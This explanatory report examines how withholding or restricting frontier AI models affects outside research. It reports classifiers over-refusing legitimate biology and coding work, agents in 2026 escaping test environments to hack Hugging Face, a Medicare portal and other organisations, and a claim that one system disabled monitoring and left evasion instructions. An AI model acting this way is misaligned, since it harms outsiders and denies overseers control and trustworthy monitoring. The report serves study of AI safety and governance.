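Nobody can observe the research that a general release would have produced. Ten thousand vulnerabilities is a large number, but it does not show whether general access to Mythos in April would have led to slightly more useful discoveries or several times as many. Claiming that "most" research continued requires knowing how much there would have been with a general release.

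Comparing the months before and after 9 June would not settle whether the delay slowed research. The public received Fable with guardrails that Anthropic had added during the delay, so its users could not do everything Glasswing partners could do with Mythos Preview. Any surge of discoveries in the summer could have come from the release, from rival models, which were also improving, or from methods the partners had worked out in the spring.

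OpenAI also chose which of its model's answers to publish. Sutherland wants it to publish the problems the model failed to solve too, which the company says number in the thousands. Willison made a similar point about the ten August results. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but did not say how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them. Without a record of the failures, an outsider cannot tell how productive the model would be for a scientist who had one particular problem to solve.

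AI Futures Notes argues that limited access for outsiders probably misses most of the benefits of a public release, including better understanding and wider public awareness of what a model can really do. The post adds that withholding a model while development continues widens the internal-public gap, the difference in capability between the models a company uses itself and those the public can use. It tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. No figures support the claim about limited access, which the author calls a guess, and defenders of the release principle have no figures for the opposite claim either.

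Developers could produce better evidence by allocating early access at random. If more qualified laboratories applied than a developer could safely supervise, it could draw lots and later compare the work of the laboratories that got the model with the work of those that did not. This would measure how much a scientist loses by waiting, though it would miss what users outside those laboratories might have done.

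### Using AI without advancing it

In the slowdown that Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours describes, building stops while use continues, which is the reverse of the defenders' argument. She thinks little would be lost for now, because today's models could still transform science and medicine, and people have "barely scratched the surface" of what those models can do.

Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarised a 2023 debate in which most proposals for a pause already took this form. Governments would ban models trained with more computing power than, for example, GPT-4, while smaller models and new uses would remain legal, perhaps under a regulator.

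Both proposals claim that research can continue, but they protect different research:

| Kind of research | The release waits, development continues | Development stops, present models stay in use |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | Continues inside the company; rivals have less to learn from | Stops for stronger models; smaller experiments may continue |
| Safety research | Staff and chosen partners can study the new model | Researchers can study present models, but no stronger ones |
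| Science done with AI | Staff and partners use the new model; others use older ones | Everyone uses present models; nobody gets a better one |

The effect of a hold on release depends on who has access to the model, while the effect of a halt to development depends on what people do with the models they already have. A university chemist might therefore prefer a halt in its first months, when she would have the same tools as everyone else, but regret it later if a stronger model could have solved her problem.

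Mathematical results from 2026 suggest that a halt could later hold back research considerably. OpenAI announced one notable result from an unreleased model in May, ten from Astra in August and hundreds from a further model in October. If most of the October results survive checking, a halt in the spring might have deprived mathematics of a good deal, no matter how much mathematicians could still have done with the models of the time. The comparison is rough because the counts also depend on how many problems OpenAI chose to attempt and how many answers it chose to publish. Mathematics may also be a poor guide to medicine, where a promising idea still has to go through laboratory work and clinical trials.

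Anthropic partly took the converse approach in the autumn, when it postponed pretraining while customers kept using, and even receiving, other models. Tech Trenches points out that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei's essay about the delay. Scientists who used Claude therefore lost nothing immediately from the postponement. Anthropic's separate hold on the general release of new frontier models affects them sooner.

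A short halt may also delay capabilities research by less than its own length. Participants in the 2023 debate expected that companies would need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so a six-month pause might have changed little. Some feared a sudden jump in capabilities afterwards, because chips would keep improving during a pause and companies would then use the better hardware all at once. If that happened, scientists would get the delayed advance in one step, and safety researchers would have less chance to study the stages in between.

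The converse argument is weakest for AI research itself, because a person can use a model and advance AI in the same act. An engineer who asks Claude to design a better training method is both using it and helping to build its successor, whereas a biologist who asks it to analyse an experiment is only using it. Rodriguez reports OpenAI's claim that its AI agents now do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. If a halt applied only to large training runs, those agents could spend the halt preparing the next run. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period distinguishes projects by purpose, but the company itself decides which ones count as capabilities research.

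## What do outside researchers lose when a model is withheld or restricted?

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic used its Mythos and Opus models to design proteins and do analytical chemistry tasks, both typical of early drug development. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that the company's most capable model blocked its users from doing life science research at the time. Researchers inside Anthropic could use a Mythos model, but most biochemists elsewhere who wanted to try the same approach had to use a weaker one.

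How much outside researchers lose depends on the access their work needs. Scientists who use AI as a tool usually only need to query the model. Some projects also need fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller body of data, such as a laboratory's own results. Researchers studying how the model works inside need its weights, and they may need the training data to find out where a behaviour came from. Developers of closed models seldom give outsiders more than queries and some fine-tuning, so outsiders can't do some of this research even after a general release.

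A developer can also release a model but restrict what it will do. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how this works for Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous content. When a classifier detects a request it covers, a less capable Opus model answers instead.

### Biologists and chemists

Most biologists and chemists only need to query a model, but they ask about subjects where harmless and harmful work look alike. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

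At its launch in June, Fable 5 blocked almost all biology queries. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that even asking "What is protein?" sent a user to a weaker model, though this stopped within days. Anthropic had expected complaints but reasoned that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Releasing Fable when it did gave other users the model sooner, but the blocking mostly affected biologists.

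On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that cut these diversions by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The change helped patients, students and doctors more than researchers. Fable still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that it "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". That month the company also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists in laboratories led by a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution. But it said in *Expanding our support for scientists* that biologists and chemists would still be limited to Opus-class models.

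On some tasks the weaker model is only slightly weaker. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target. Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards switched off, which beat the previous Mythos. Ordinary customers use Opus with the safeguards on, so these figures compare the models, not what customers get. They suggest that a protein designer loses more from refusals than from having to use Opus instead of Mythos.

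Developers' main answer is trusted access, which means checking who a customer is and then relaxing the safeguards. In April 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind, its model for life sciences research, to selected enterprise customers. It reserved access for organisations that work on human health, do legitimate research and have strong security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). By June, eligible organisations worldwide could apply, according to Tarre's *OpenAI updates GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Anthropic set up a similar programme with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by August. Vetted life scientists can now apply through it for access to Mythos 5.2.

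A second OpenAI programme covers biology work with the company's mainline models. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires applicants to prove their identity and affiliation, and their research purpose must fit their institution's mission. They must also commit to internal security measures, such as naming someone to monitor insider threats and reporting any suspected misuse within 24 hours. If someone breaches the terms while using the access and a third party makes a claim, the customer must cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that cannot legally agree to this.

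A pharmaceutical company or large university can meet these conditions with staff it already has. A two-person start-up would struggle to do so, and a retired scientist or a student working alone has no institution to apply through.

Anthropic has also begun to do its own biology research. It runs a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area and bought the company Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026). A spokesperson said the laboratory is not specifically for drug discovery, and Anthropic says it wants to work on diseases that the industry neglects. Still, a biotech company that applies for access may be applying to a future competitor. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has turned anyone down for this reason, but an applicant would find it hard to tell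 if it had.

### Security researchers

Security researchers also work mainly through queries, but they often need the model to run code. Their difficulty is that a defender who wants to prove a flaw is real asks for a working exploit, just as an attacker does.

PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code began refusing exploit development and vulnerability analysis that it had handled days earlier. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton, a researcher whose work was blocked, describes applying for an exemption and getting it within a few days. The exemption covered "dual-use" work, which has legitimate defensive purposes, but not activities such as writing ransomware. He thought the remaining controls were more of a suggestion than a hard barrier.

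Fable 5 made the problem worse. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. The margin is wide so that someone who tricks the classifier into letting slightly too much through will usually reach only harmless material.

Despite the margin, Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including American researchers. Fable did not return until 1 July.

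When Anthropic investigated, every model it tested, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It admitted that this classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. If Anthropic's tests were right, the classifier barely hinders attackers, because they can get the same demonstration from other models.

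Security researchers can now apply for wider access than Project Glasswing offered its first partners in the spring. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models:

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
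| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on computer systems to test them, exploit development | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Two weeks, but reviews are taking longer |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations, up to 25 users each | None; the US government helps review applicants |

Individuals verify themselves with a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also supply their legal name, address and registration number. To get Red Team Access, a small testing firm without recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates and supply recent evidence of its work.

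An independent bug hunter can therefore use Mythos to confirm a flaw, perhaps within days of applying, but cannot get the tier meant for developing exploits. University groups may also have trouble getting access. Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from in-house testing teams, commercial testing firms and government teams, and a group that builds exploits to study them does not clearly fit any of these categories.

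### How often do safeguards refuse legitimate work?

There are many complaints about false refusals but few measurements of the share of legitimate requests that safeguards block. *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, protested that Fable flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called Fable's safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

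The 85 per cent that Anthropic measured is a relative reduction. If a classifier had diverted every question a biologist asked, a cut of that size would still leave about one in seven diverted. The figure is also an average over everyone who uses Anthropic's products, and Fable is more likely to divert a virologist's questions than most other users'.

The most informative comparison so far comes from Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of multi-step scientific tasks. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. Because the two are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. The gap is small, but it is an average, so a scientist whose whole field is restricted could lose far more. It also understates how often the safeguards intervened, because a weaker model that takes over may still finish the task.

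A better test would use real requests from working scientists in several fields. Experts with no stake in the result would judge which requests were legitimate, and the testers would publish how many of the legitimate requests each model refused or passed to a weaker model. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the frontier models of 2026. Until someone does, neither critics nor developers can show how much science false refusals hold back.

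Developers respond to complaints. Anthropic fixed the protein question in days and made its broad revision in two months. But the classifier it trained after the export controls made false refusals more common in programming, so government pressure can undo improvements made in response to users.

### Independent safety researchers

When a developer withholds a model, safety researchers can't study it or use it in their work. AI Futures Notes points out that a better model could automate some of that work. Public access lets researchers use the model, but many safety questions can't be answered by queries alone.

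Stephen Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. Auditors with "black-box" access can only send queries and observe the outputs. They may discover that a model misbehaves on some prompt, but they learn little about the prompts they did not try. "White-box" access lets them work with the weights and the model's internal calculations. They can search systematically for inputs that cause failures, look for signs of what the model is representing, and fine-tune it to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results, which help auditors decide where to look. Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should state what access they had, because readers cannot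 otherwise tell how far to trust an audit that found no problems.

Deeper access could give people more chances to steal the weights. Casper and colleagues argue that a developer can let auditors run white-box tests on its own servers without handing over the weights, or invite them to work on site under legal duties of confidentiality. This would be slower and more expensive than a public service, but it would address much of the concern about theft. The case for deeper access has also grown stronger since 2024, because Anthropic itself has warned that models may recognise tests. White-box methods might catch a model that behaves well only during tests, although the tools for interpreting a model's internal calculations are still imperfect.

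Researchers who can query a model still risk losing their accounts or being sued, because testing whether it will help with a crime can look to the developer just like attempting the crime. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued that companies' terms of service and account suspensions discourage this work, and that the companies' own researcher programmes reach too few people and lack the independence to replace it. They asked developers to promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical safe harbour). To stop criminals from claiming the same protection, independent bodies such as universities could vet the researchers, or the developer could offer a transparent appeal.

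Developers have since adopted small parts of this. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a channel through the platform HackerOne for researchers to report ways around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, but the channel takes only that kind of finding and does not promise protection to someone who studies privacy or deception. In their trusted-access programmes, developers have kept the discretion that worried Longpre and colleagues. OpenAI can suspend access to its biology programme whenever it thinks this necessary, "in its sole discretion", and Anthropic claims a similar power over its cybersecurity programme when it sees activity that violates its policies. Outside evaluators placed inside the companies may see far more than other researchers, but most independent researchers will not be given such a position.

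### Academic AI researchers

Academics who study AI often need a model's weights and the ability to fine-tune it, and sometimes its training data. They could not get the weights of the leading closed models before 2026 either, so when a model is withheld, they mostly lose a research assistant that could write code and help design experiments.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it deliberately took some of that assistance away. The system card stated that safeguards would limit the model's help with "frontier LLM development", or work on the most advanced language models. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes the card's examples, including pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Users whose requests set off these safeguards got worse help without being told.

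This made Fable unreliable to study as well as to use. A researcher who measured its skill at machine learning could not tell whether a poor result came from the model or from the hidden safeguard. After a day of protest, Anthropic announced that the affected requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 instead. The company explained in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses. It had hidden the safeguard in order to release Fable quickly with few false positives, and now called this "the wrong tradeoff".

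Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. There is a reasonable argument for keeping it, since AI Futures Notes suggests that such safeguards might limit how much a public release speeds up rivals' AI research. The rule, read literally, also spares most academics, because few of them build frontier models. But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objects that the border between frontier development and other AI research, including much safety research, is extremely blurry. For example, a group studying how the choice of training data makes a model deceptive may have to build a pretraining pipeline.

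The restriction also affects researchers unequally. Anthropic's own engineers now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research, while customers get a weaker model for the same work for as long as the safeguard is in place. Fortune (2026) reports that Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, that the company with the top-ranked model should let everyone else use it for frontier AI work but not do so itself. He claimed that the frontier would then "by definition" not advance, but a rival could use the model to overtake the leader, which would advance the frontier. Howard's rule would still distribute access more evenly and deny the leader the advantage of building on its own best model.

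### Are open weights the remedy?

With open weights, a researcher doesn't need a developer's permission. She can inspect the model's internal calculations, fine-tune it on confidential data that must not leave her hospital, and keep an exact copy so that others can repeat her experiment years later. No one can suspend her account or change the safeguards halfway through a study. But she needs enough computing power to run the model, which can be expensive if the model is large, and weights alone do not reveal the training data. A few developers, such as the Allen Institute for AI with its OLMo models, publish the data too, but these models are not at the frontier.

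Open models are now close enough to the frontier to be useful for much of this work. Epoch AI estimates that they are only about four months behind closed ones. But four months can matter a great deal, as Anthropic's public model improved from 52.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench-Science in September, with Fable 5.1, to 74.6 per cent in November, with Fable 5.2. The four-month lag is also measured against released models, so it understates how far open models are behind the ones developers use themselves. Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model 15 weeks before the public did, so a university that relied on open weights might expect to get an equivalent more than seven months after Anthropic's staff.

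Safety researchers can examine an open model as thoroughly as Casper and colleagues would wish, but a closed model trained on different data and with different methods may have different faults. General findings about how language models work are likely to carry over to closed models better than a finding that one open model is honest.

Open weights are riskiest in the fields where closed models have the strictest filters. Developers cannot recall published weights, so a model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon would remain available after its developer discovered the mistake. If open models reach that level a few months after closed ones, Anthropic's biology filters will have delayed access to such help by only those few months. Developers of open models might prevent this by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, but that would also make the models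 less useful to the virologists whose requests Fable refuses.

The case for open weights is much stronger for most mathematics and physics, and for much AI research, than for virology or the study of the most capable closed models. For those last two, supervised access on the developer's own servers is probably better, and it would help outsiders more if someone other than the developer decided who qualifies.

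## When is the research itself unsafe?

Supervised access on a developer's own servers keeps a dangerous model away from most people who might misuse it, but it does not protect the public from the developer's own work with the model. The claim that research can continue while release is delayed depends on this work being safe. It was sometimes unsafe in 2026, when models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the systems of organisations that had no part in the research.

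### Three routes to harm before release

METR argued in January 2025 that testing a model before release comes too late to prevent some harms. Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must already take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result. METR wants the same for models that could automate AI research or help build advanced biological weapons, because such models could harm the public while they are still inside the company.

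Someone could steal the model weights, or the technical secrets needed to train a similar model. Testing before release does little to prevent this, because the theft can happen before the tests are finished. METR calls training a model harder to reverse than using one because the weights remain after the training run ends. A developer could delete them, but it would lose everything it had spent on the run, and deletion wouldn't help if someone had already stolen a copy. METR therefore recommends that developers secure the weights they have before they train more powerful models.

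The nearest case from 2026, the unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, was less serious than theft because the outsiders did not get the weights and Anthropic could still shut them out. They used knowledge from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*. Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* cites an older case, Meta's LLaMA, whose weights leaked in 2023. Meta had already sent the weights to approved outside researchers, so the leak is better evidence of the risks of a limited release than of the security of a developer's own servers.

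METR's second concern is that employees could misuse a model for ideological or practical reasons, and it adds that society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use extremely powerful AI. If staff start using a model before anyone tests it, the test comes too late to prevent this misuse. The risk is hard to judge from outside because a company has little reason to publicise a case of misuse. In the 2026 incidents described below, the models exceeded their authority without an employee telling them to. METR's remedies include closer monitoring of internal use and much stronger protection for whistleblowers.

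The third possibility is that a model pursues goals nobody intended. METR's examples are a model that sabotages AI research, copies its own weights off the company's hardware, or recruits human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training, before any employee has used the model for real work. When METR published the essay, this was mostly a forecast. A year later, METR had begun to look for evidence inside the companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text of the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

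METR considers testing before release probably necessary, but it also wants developers to start earlier, to forecast what a model will be able to do, and to avoid developing models that their safeguards could not handle. The argument does not extend to most AI research, which uses models that could not do much harm in anyone's hands. The theft of such a model would mainly be a commercial loss, so the defenders' answer still holds for that research.

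### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own with software tools, escaped a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face's platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Програма від OpenAI вирвалася з-під контролю*, an article on the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, gives the dates from a Reuters report. The agent first tried to leave the environment on 9 July, and the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. OpenAI's staff found traces of the attack in their logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

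Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) appeared before the company knew whose agent had attacked it. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but it had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. The attack log contained more than 17,000 events. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the incident also affected four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

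Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the models behind the attack had been running without their usual guardrails because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the test environment.

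OpenAI then reviewed its agents' past activity and found an earlier intrusion. On 18 June, an agent had gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) calls this possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The agent reached non-public files and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI says the agent saw only aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and neither the company nor the government has found evidence that it reached patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government still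 set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site.

During an internal evaluation, OpenAI set an agent to research public spending on medicine. When a portal denied it access to some information, the agent got around the restriction, although it had not been looking for security flaws. A developer therefore cannot tell how safe an experiment is from its subject alone. An agent that can use the internet and is good at finding ways past obstacles may do harm even while looking up health statistics.

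Anthropic began a review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that one model got into a production database, another published malicious software that ended up on 15 real systems, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets. The earliest incidents dated from April. *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (O'Neill and Ghaffary) reports that neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed the incidents.

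Such failures were rare. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, a law firm's client note, reports six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But a developer that runs more than a hundred thousand tests should still expect a few breaches, and the same rate would matter far more with a model that could do greater damage each time. OpenAI has also counted far more affected organisations than the famous cases suggest. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), and OpenAI separately disclosed that its models had gone beyond their intended boundaries in tests run by outside evaluators.

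### How well do the incidents fit METR's warning?

These incidents confirm that a model can harm outsiders before its release, but they are weaker evidence that models develop goals of their own. The Medicare agent was trying to answer the question it had been given. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and Claude treated the real organisations as part of the exercise. Claude did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the test environments. However, O'Neill and Ghaffary report that an older Claude model continued after it had evidence that it was on the open internet, while the most recent one stopped. Bad containment explains how the older model reached a real target, but it doesn't explain why the model continued.

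LB.ua relays a more worrying claim from Reuters' sources. Before the July attack, OpenAI's system had allegedly switched off monitoring and left instructions for future versions on how to get around internal restrictions. The claim rests on anonymous accounts, but if it is accurate, this behavior is much closer to the sabotage METR described.

The cases also show that a model can be more dangerous in research than after release. Developers often switch off safeguards during tests to learn what the model can do without them. Anthropic's three models ran without the protections that its public tools normally have. With those protections, the released version would probably refuse a customer's request to break into a company.

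A developer that promises to release only safe models must test them, and a realistic test of hacking ability can go wrong in the ways described above. Anthropic wrote that it tests a model this way before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of". Skipping the tests would avoid that danger, but the company would then have less information when deciding whether to release the model. Anthropic concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security as its other systems.

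The people affected also learned of the danger late, or from their own investigations. OpenAI says it discovered the Medicare intrusion in August, but it did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion. METR had complained in 2025 that companies which develop models in secret expose the public to risks without its knowledge or consent. Customers might have reported a released product that behaved this way, but the developer may be the only one able to trace an unreleased model's activity to its source.

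### OpenAI takes its training offline

OpenAI's response to these incidents is the best example so far of a developer making research safer without ending it. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused all frontier model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately and resumed what it judged safe. Fortune reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest reinforcement learning runs stayed on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring and isolated its test environments more strictly, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research".

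These measures were not enough. In September, a model being trained in an environment that should have had no internet access got online and reached another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still gave models an indirect connection to the outside. The company fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, improved its systems for monitoring and shutting down agents, and resumed training on 1 October.

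OpenAI's main change was to remove internet access from frontier training altogether. Agents still practise with browsers and other software, but they now work in an "offline world" of saved web pages, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says the live internet is unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation". If that is right, the company had been exposing outsiders to a risk that its research mostly did not require, and it gave up much less by removing that risk than it would have by abandoning the research.

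Some research probably suffers. A saved page does not change when an agent does something the developer did not anticipate, so agents may be less well prepared for real websites. OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained how good those safeguards would have to be.

While testing its defences, OpenAI also found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much popular web software uses. An update has since fixed the flaw, which benefits people outside the company. This was the kind of security research that Project Glasswing had set out to do in the spring, and it came from an attempt to contain unreleased OpenAI models.

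Offline training addresses only part of the danger. It does not prevent an employee from misusing a model. It may make it harder to send stolen weights out of the company, but that depends on the whole network, not just the parts the agents can reach. OpenAI resumed internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and its staff can give a model internet access at that stage. The Medicare intrusion happened during an evaluation, so the remaining risk depends heavily on which evaluations OpenAI's "most" does not include.

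No one outside the company had confirmed all the repairs either. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times. This gap is significant because OpenAI's own assurance relies on monitoring. The company said its tests had found no way for agents to reach the internet that was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors, but a test that relies on those monitors could miss anything they miss.

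By early September, Anthropic had also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to Fortune (2026). Before OpenAI took its training offline, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told the magazine that serious preventative controls across the industry "still seem to be missing".

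### How biology restricts experiments

A drug company needs approval to sell a drug, but biologists must follow safety rules in the laboratory whether or not they hope to sell anything. The field has twice paused a class of experiments while people worked out the rules.

The first pause concerned recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in the journal *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put genes from animal viruses, including ones that cause tumours, into DNA that could multiply in bacteria. The scientists feared that such bacteria might escape and infect people.

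The moratorium was voluntary and applied to kinds of experiment, so it left no official list of stopped projects. It lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. Participants agreed that most of the work could proceed under containment that matched the estimated risk, but that a few experiments should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of medical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment and, for riskier experiments, also required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

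The containment rules delayed some work for longer than the moratorium had. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to put the human insulin gene into bacteria had to take the experiment to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where it failed. A competing team at Genentech and the City of Hope medical centre still produced human insulin in bacteria that year, because it built the gene from synthetic DNA, which the strictest rules did not cover. From 1979 the NIH relaxed the rules in stages, as experience suggested that most experiments were less dangerous than scientists had feared.

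The second pause was narrower but much longer. Some gain-of-function experiments make a virus more infectious or more harmful to learn how it might come to threaten people. On 17 October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. It also asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. By the NIH's count, the pause initially affected 21 projects. The agency later let ten of them continue. The other eleven, eight on influenza and three on MERS, stayed on hold until the pause ended on 19 December 2017.

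These groups mainly lost time studying which genetic changes would make a virus spread more easily or cause worse disease. Supporters thought the answers would help health agencies recognise dangerous strains early and prepare vaccines, while critics doubted that the benefit justified the risk of an accident. Routine studies of naturally occurring viruses continued. Some groups were still delayed after the pause ended, because a new system of government review replaced it. Two well-known bird flu projects had to pass that review before they could resume, and their approval became public only in early 2019.

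### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biological pauses support METR's point that a government or a profession can restrict dangerous experiments and let related research continue. OpenAI's offline training resembles the Asilomar approach, since the work resumed under stricter containment. But biologists could define the dangerous experiments fairly narrowly. The 2014 pause covered experiments with one aim on three groups of viruses. A frontier training run can improve a model's skill at chemistry, programming and hacking at once, so a developer cannot simply cancel the hacking part. The developer may also not know how well the model can hack until it has trained and tested the model.

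AI research has no close equivalent of the weakened bacteria either. Stolen bacteria would have died outside special conditions, whereas stolen model weights run on any sufficiently powerful computers. A virus also cannot look for a way out of a laboratory, but an AI agent can search for weaknesses in its containment, so a test environment that held one model may not hold a more capable successor.

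AI is easier to deal with in other ways. An escaped pathogen can spread from person to person, and no one can recall it, whereas Hugging Face could rebuild its machines and replace its credentials. Recovery may not be possible with a more capable model, but the known damage in 2026 was closer to that of a computer break-in than that of an epidemic. AI developers can also replace some dangerous conditions easily, as OpenAI did with its saved web pages. A virologist studying whether a change makes a virus spread more easily may have no safe substitute that gives the same answer.

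The two fields also differ in who can enforce a pause. The US government paid for gain-of-function projects, so it could stop them by withholding money. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so a government would need a law to pause it. The scientists of 1974 relied on one another's goodwill, and most of them worked in universities, where a seven-month delay might cause someone to miss out on a discovery but would not threaten an employer's revenue.

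## How much have safety delays slowed AI development?

The biologists' pauses lasted months or years. AI developers' pauses in 2026 lasted days or weeks, and in every case the company continued part of its research. A six-week delay may therefore set AI back by only a few days, while a two-week delay can set it back by a month if a developer repeats it with every new model.

### What stopped and what continued

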